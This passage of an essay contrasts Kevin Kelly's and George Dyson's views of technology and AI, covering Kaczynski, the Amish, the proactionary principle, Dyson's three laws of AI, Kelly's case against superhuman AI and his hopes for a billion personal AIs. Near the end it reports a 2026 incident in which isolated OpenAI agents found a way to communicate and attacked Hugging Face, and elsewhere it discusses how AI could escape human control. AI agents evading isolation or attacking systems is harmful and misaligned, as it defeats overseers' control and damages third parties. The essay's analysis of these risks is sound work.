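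Morozov also notices that Kelly counts human rights and education as technologies when he praises the technium, but means gadgets when he recommends more technology. The broader definition inflates technology's surplus of good over harm. If a law stops a factory from poisoning a river, the law counts as a benefit of technology, even though the factory was the problem.

### What the Unabomber saw and what the Amish do

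Ted Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign to win an audience for his manifesto against industrial society. Kelly condemns the murders but agrees with much of the manifesto's analysis. He accepts that technology is a self-perpetuating system, that it harms both people and nature, and that tools that start as optional can become nearly compulsory. As more people drive, for example, money moves from public transport to roads, bus services get worse, and more people need cars.

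This is the evidence that was missing for the feedback loop. Someone who would rather take the bus ends up buying a car, although nobody decided that everyone should have one. Butler's argument about competition works in much the same way. Kaczynski also predicted that people would hand over decisions to machines little by little, until "turning them off would amount to suicide". Kelly finds this hard to argue against. He writes that algorithms already run communications and electrical grids, and that switching them off is not an option for such services.

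Kelly disagrees with Kaczynski about freedom. Kaczynski could choose when to hoe potatoes at his Montana cabin, but he had few other choices. Kelly writes that billions of people leave mountain shacks much like Kaczynski's for cities, knowing what they give up, because cities offer more choices. He admits that self-reinforcing technologies "would be a type of noose" if people lost more choices than they gained, so his whole disagreement with Kaczynski depends on there being a net gain. The migration is good evidence that cities are better than poor villages. It is weaker evidence about most decisions on technology, because those are between options such as more roads and more buses, rather than between everything and nothing.

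The Amish make such decisions together. Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS*, an admiring review, describes Amish early adopters who try new gadgets and report how they affect the rhythm of community life. Deciding together helps with the problem of the car, because a community can refuse something that its members could not easily refuse alone. Kelly admires the strong families and mutual support of the Amish, but he thinks they give up too much. He told his launch-day audience that an Amish girl will become a housewife and mother, and a boy a farmer or tradesman, but never a mathematician. Reagle's review of the book, also titled *What Technology Wants*, reports Kelly's further argument that humanity as a whole cannot wait 50 to 100 years, as the Amish do, to see how a technology works out for others.

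### Trying things out

For those who go first, Kelly recommends the proactionary principle, under which people try a new technology, watch it and correct it in use instead of banning it until someone proves it safe. Reagle lists four steps: anticipating effects, assessing them continually, ranking the risks and quickly correcting any harm.

Kelly's favourite example, the pesticide DDT, shows how this might work. Before anyone sprayed it, researchers would try to foresee its effects on wildlife as well as insects. They would keep checking once farmers were using it, and would compare the harm it did with that of malaria. If the authorities found serious damage, they would stop farmers from spraying whole cotton fields, but would look for what Kelly calls a better "job" for DDT rather than ban it altogether. He suggests spraying it around houses, where he says it saves lives with very little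 environmental impact.

Nye fears that if people believe technology has its own agenda, they will see little point in regulating it. This is a fair criticism of the book's rhetoric, but less so of the proactionary principle, which requires constant monitoring and someone with the power to step in. *Technophilia's Big Tent*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is more generous, describing Kelly as an optimist who rejects submitting to inexorable trends and wants people to make better choices.

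It is less clear who would do the correcting. Boing Boing complains that Kelly understates the power of monopolies and of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the agencies that should restrain them. A dominant company may profit from a harm and be able to delay its correction. Morozov asks whether Facebook's attempt to redefine privacy is an "ordained trajectory", in Kelly's phrase, or just a company maximising its profit. If people mistake a company's pursuit of profit for an ordained trajectory, they may adapt to something they could have stopped.

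Correction may also come too late. A technology is easiest to correct while it is still optional, but its harms may become obvious only after people depend on it. If the first serious error is irreversible, even quick correction will not undo it.

### Dyson and Kelly in conversation

Kelly only asks questions in his 2012 Wired interview with Dyson, *Q&A* (Kelly, 2012), so his side of any disagreement has to come from *What Technology Wants*. The two share a good deal. Dyson describes code that replicates and evolves beyond anyone's supervision, and his advice to technology companies, "Hire biologists!", could have come from *Out of Control*. But Kelly's word "technium" never comes up in the interview. Dyson talks instead about the "digital universe", which is narrower and consists of code and the machines that run it, and he does not claim that it is heading towards anything good.

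Kelly and Dyson tell the history of the computer differently. Kelly notes that Konrad Zuse built a binary computer in Germany in 1941, independently of von Neumann, and takes this as a sign that the invention was inevitable. Dyson stresses luck, telling Kelly that von Neumann's design "just happened to have a head start" and that it reached IBM without patent restrictions because von Neumann was a consultant there. The builders of an earlier American computer, the ENIAC, started a promising company but mysteriously lost their security clearance and, with it, their government contracts.

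Both accounts can be true if the computer was inevitable but its design was not. But Dyson adds that computers still run on that design 60 years later. Kelly allows that early choices can become necessities. If those choices can last this long, they deserve more attention than they get in a theory of inevitable forms.

Dyson is also more cheerful in the interview than in his warnings about people who stop thinking. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell in advance what every possible program will do. Dyson infers that no government or company can ever completely control digital life, and he finds this reassuring. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because a government could cut off the power or permit only programs simple enough to check.

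If Dyson is right, however, the wildness that stops a dictator from taking control also stops everyone else. He says computers increasingly write instructions for each other "without us". In his 2012 conversation on Edge, he complained that people see this universe of numbers only in terms of what the numbers can do for them. Kelly's surplus has the same limitation, because it is measured by the choices technology offers people. The number of choices could keep rising even if people were losing the ability to choose well, which is what worries Dyson.

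The Princeton computer is a hard case for Kelly's sum. The government paid for it in order to do calculations for hydrogen bombs, and Dyson calls this "a deal with the devil". So far, the computer has probably done far more good than the bomb has done harm. But a yearly surplus leaves out most of the harm that hydrogen bombs can do, because it has not happened yet.

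## Who controls AI: Dyson and Kelly from 2017 to 2026

In 2012 Dyson described a world that ran on code, though machines were writing more and more of it. By 2019 he thought code no longer explained who was in control. Kelly had meanwhile argued that superhuman AI was a myth, and by 2026 he expected a world full of AIs that deal mostly with one another.

### Control without a controller

In *Childhood's End*, a New Year's essay for Edge, Dyson (2019) writes that programmers once controlled computers by writing their instructions. Then computers multiplied faster than people could write for them, and machines began giving instructions to other machines. Now, he writes, most people spend most of their time following instructions from computers. He took his title from Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 novel, in which benevolent aliens bring humanity many conveniences, and he remarks that the story "does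 not end well".

Dyson explains this by saying that networks of digital machines have begun to work as analog computers. He uses "analog computing" to mean computing with continuous quantities, where the complexity lies in the pattern of connections rather than in written instructions. *The Third Law* (Dyson, 2019), his essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, illustrates the difference between digital and analog methods with two ways to find the middle of a road. A surveyor can do it digitally by measuring the road's width in some unit and dividing by two. The analog method is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half. This method uses no program, and Dyson thinks brains have none either.

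A live traffic map shows how digital machines could add up to something similar. Drivers get the map in exchange for reporting their position and speed. Suppose a motorway takes 20 minutes and a back road takes 30, and an accident slows the motorway to 45. Phones on the motorway report lower speeds, the map turns red, and drivers who have not yet reached the junction take the back road. It fills up and slows down until both routes take about equally long, and then drivers stop switching. Nobody has decided how many cars should go each way. No single report matters much, because the map responds to the whole stream, like a vacuum tube responding to a flow of electrons. Dyson concludes that the system has no controlling model "except the system itself".

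He is right that traffic can settle into a pattern nobody chose. But a company writes the software that turns the reports into colours and routes. The company can decide whether to send cars past a school, or whether to send everyone down the back road at once, which would only move the jam. Loren Carpenter had the same kind of power over the crowd that played Pong, because he set the rule for averaging their inputs, though they controlled the paddles.

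Dyson wavers on this point. He writes in *Childhood's End* that "No one is at the controls", but also that new gatekeepers rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. Both can be true if these companies have power over people but can't predict or fully direct what people do with their systems. But a government that believed only the first statement would conclude that there was nobody to regulate.

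Dyson's book *Analogia* (2020), quoted at length in The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future*, places this change in a history of four epochs. In the first, people made tools by hand and nature remained in control. In the second, machines began to reproduce other machines, and in the third, digital codes began to copy themselves. In the fourth, as Dyson tells it, machines and nature took each other's side, and humans are "still in the loop but no longer in control". In 1997 Dyson only suspected that nature was on the side of the machines. By 2020 he presented this as history, although the claim was no easier to test.

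In *Analogia*, Dyson argues that people who blame "the algorithm" for their loss of agency are mistaken, because no identifiable algorithm is in control any more. He thinks the fourth epoch returns people to the conditions of the first, when they lived among powers they neither controlled nor fully understood, and he advises looking back to it for help in adjusting. Humans survived the first epoch as a species, but a great many people died of things they could not control.

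### The third law and the limits of proof

*The Third Law* lists three laws of artificial intelligence. The first, which Dyson credits to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. The second, from John von Neumann, is that a complex system is its own simplest description, so trying to reduce its behaviour to a formula makes matters more complicated. The third is that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

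Dyson points out that people can build things they do not understand. This is a loophole in the third law, which might otherwise comfort people who think nobody can build a superhuman machine before understanding intelligence. He concludes that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that trust in true AI will always be a matter of faith.

Dyson does not spell out the steps, but one can reconstruct them. A proof that an AI is good would need an exact description of the AI, an exact definition of "good" and a chain of reasoning from one to the other. Engineers have the description, since they can list every number in a trained model. But if the second law holds, no shorter description is enough, so the reasoning has to cover the whole model in every situation it might encounter. If the third law holds, nobody will understand the model well enough to find a shortcut. Defining "good" is a separate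 and perhaps harder problem.

This does not rule out proofs of narrower claims. Engineers could in principle prove that an airliner's software never passes on a command to bank beyond 67 degrees, without understanding the pilot's brain. They could also prove that a filter blocks every message from an AI except those on an approved list. That proof would hold however complicated the AI was, but it would not cover what people do after reading an approved message.

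Ashby's law is also less restrictive than Dyson suggests. It requires only that a controller have enough different responses to counter the disturbances that matter. A thermostat is far simpler than the house it heats and needs only two responses, on and off. An overseer would therefore have to match an AI only in the respects that could cause harm, though that may still be a lot to match.

The third law also treats understanding as all or nothing. Neurologists cannot fully explain how a brain thinks, yet they can often tell from a patient's symptoms which part is damaged. Engineers might similarly learn enough about parts of an AI to notice some kinds of problems, though that would fall well short of proof.

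### Does it matter that the machines are digital?

An obvious objection to Dyson is that today's AI models run on digital chips, which do arithmetic on numbers of limited precision. He himself classes most neural networks as simulations by digital computers, unlike the ones that evolved in nature. But he replies that digital components can form an analog system, just as engineers once built digital computers out of vacuum tubes, which are analog components.

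Dyson defended the distinction in a discussion with a group of scientists, published in *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (Dyson, 2019). Danny Hillis wondered whether Dyson was making too much of it, and Dyson answered, "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it." Hillis regarded the choice between continuous and discrete signals as an engineering decision about how to deal with noise. Seth Lloyd added that Claude Shannon had settled the question in the 1940s by showing that a noisy continuous signal with limited power and bandwidth carries a definite number of bits. Rodney Brooks thought what mattered was how a system is organised.

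Dyson then fell back on a different claim, that such a system has no program in which someone could change a bit to get a different outcome. This is the part of his argument worth keeping, and Kelly praises neural networks in *Still Out of Control* for much the same reason. But digital hardware gives engineers powers that nobody has over a brain. They can copy a model exactly, read every number in it, run it again on the same question and go back to last month's version. These powers help engineers control a model even if they don't understand it, and calling the system "analog" obscures them.

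At the same meeting Dyson said that he cared less about "domesticated AI", the kind companies sell, than about "wild AI" that evolves without anyone intending it. By 2025 the domesticated kind worried him too. In *George Dyson on AI*, Malik (2025) relays an account by the photographer Chris Michel, who had talked with Dyson about AI. According to Michel, Dyson is less concerned about the usual apocalyptic fears than about "Good AI", which might work so well that people gradually delegate their judgement and even their curiosity to it. This is the old question about people who stop thinking. It doesn't depend on a theory of analog computing, and it applies even to an AI that obeys every instruction, which could do this kind of damage too.

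### Kelly's case against superhuman AI

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired, Kelly (2017) tries to calm people who fear that AI will outgrow and destroy humanity. He names five assumptions behind that fear and counters each with a claim of his own.

| Assumption | Kelly's claim | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns, which people cannot do |
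| People will build a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Neither human minds nor AIs are general-purpose | Every design trades some abilities for others |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to copy human thinking | How well a mind works in real time depends on its material |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite | Science knows of no other physical dimension that is infinite |
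| An exploding superintelligence could solve most problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Experiments on living cells take time, however clever the experimenter |

Kelly calls the last assumption "thinkism". He expects hundreds of new kinds of mind that are different from human minds but not superior to them, and suggests thinking of them as artificial aliens.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, grants all five claims for the sake of argument. It argues that superintelligence could still exist, because it would only have to outperform people, not be humanlike or unlimited. The post compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these,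 so one player can be better than another even though the job takes many skills.

The reply refutes Kelly's first claim as he words it. It does not refute his point about trade-offs, since there may never be one AI that beats people at everything. But an AI might need to beat people at only a few things, such as planning and breaking into computers, for them to lose control of it. Its lack of an unrelated ability, such as a squirrel's memory for acorns, would not help anyone stop it.

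In the version of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog, The Technium, Kelly writes that he could be wrong and that people should engineer friendly AIs with values that match their own. But he thinks the danger, like that of an asteroid strike, is too unlikely to govern policy. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, while people can't estimate the risk from superhuman AI in the same way and companies are competing to build more powerful systems.

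### A billion AIs

In *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) writes that nobody knows whether intelligence has one dimension or many, although he treated the answer as plain in 2017. He now stresses that there is no theory of intelligence, and that without one nobody can predict what an AI will do. He points out that engineers spent decades building inefficient steam engines before they learned that power comes from a difference in temperature. He thinks there is a good chance that giving AI reliable values will also require a theory, and he describes current methods as unscientific trial and error.

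Dyson thinks intelligent systems are too complicated to understand, which seems to contradict Kelly directly. But people might discover general laws of intelligence and still be unable to follow what one large model is doing, just as a theory of heat explains what limits every engine without showing which bolt in a particular engine will fail. On particular systems, Kelly has moved some way towards Dyson. When Cooperman (2023), in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, asked him about his old forecasts, he replied that the world was moving towards a future he had once thought remote, in which the most complex things people use each day are "beyond any single person's comprehension". That is milder than the third law, because a team can often understand what no single member does.

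In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, Kelly (2026) answers the problem of control by proposing to spread AI out. He would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four, and he argues that AI is probably as centralised now as it will ever be. He estimates that the cost of a given level of ability halves every six to seven months. If that continued for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost roughly $1,000 to $7,000. People could then own an AI as capable as today's best and train it on their own lives and tastes without asking a company's permission.

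He admits that a personal AI of this kind would be ten years out of date, but expects it to be good enough for 99% of what people need. That may be true of ordinary work. It is less reassuring in a contest, where each side needs an AI as good as its rival's and the richest organisations would still have the newest. An AI free from anyone else's guidelines could also help its owner commit a crime.

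Sina's report *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026) describes a talk in China in which Kelly predicted that within five years 99% of AI might never come into contact with people. A person would deal with one or two assistants, which would call on hundreds or thousands of other agents to compare prices, negotiate, order and pay. He suggested that within the same five years more money might flow through this economy of agents than through the human one, but warned that his predictions could be wrong. This future is hard to reconcile with his hopes for personal AI, because people might own and train their assistant but know nothing about the other agents it uses.

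Groups of AI agents have also revived the idea of the hive mind. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, uses research on ants and bees to argue that such groups could plausibly do things that no single agent can. The comparison is loose, because an ant is simple and each of these agents can call on a powerful model. Ananthaswamy wrote the essay in response to an incident in the summer of 2026, in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The essay leaves open whether a single agent could have done the same. Either way, a developer could hardly have predicted how the agents would behave together by testing each one alone.

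Kelly remains optimistic despite this. He told Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, that it seems "kind of silly" to expect AI to bring either heaven or extinction and nothing in between. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow and uneven improvement that creates new problems at every step. He adds that people recognise a singularity, a change as large as the arrival of language, only in retrospect. If so, one could already be under way without a visible break, and the absence of such a break gives little support for expecting slow improvement.

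### What builders and governments would have to do

Dyson offers no programme, so the practical implications of his position have to be inferred. If proof is out of reach, builders should not treat an inspection of the code as a guarantee, and should test whole networks of machines and people as well as single models. If he is right about "Good AI", people also need to practise doing without it. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis could have its doctors diagnose some patients unaided, so that they can still notice when the machine is wrong. His remark about gatekeepers gives governments a reason to hold companies responsible for the rules they can still change, regardless of who or what directs the traffic. His talk of faith does not help an official decide whether a particular system is safe enough to release.

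Kelly is more explicit. He wants people to engineer friendly AIs, work on a theory of intelligence and spread ownership widely. It seems fairly safe to infer that wide ownership makes his proactionary principle harder to follow, because the principle depends on somebody being able to correct a technology in use. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own data centre, but nobody could easily recall a billion privately trained models unless their owners gave up some of the control Kelly wants them to have. Governments might have to act at the points where agents deal with the rest of the world. A bank, for instance, could refuse a suspicious payment without controlling the agent that ordered it.
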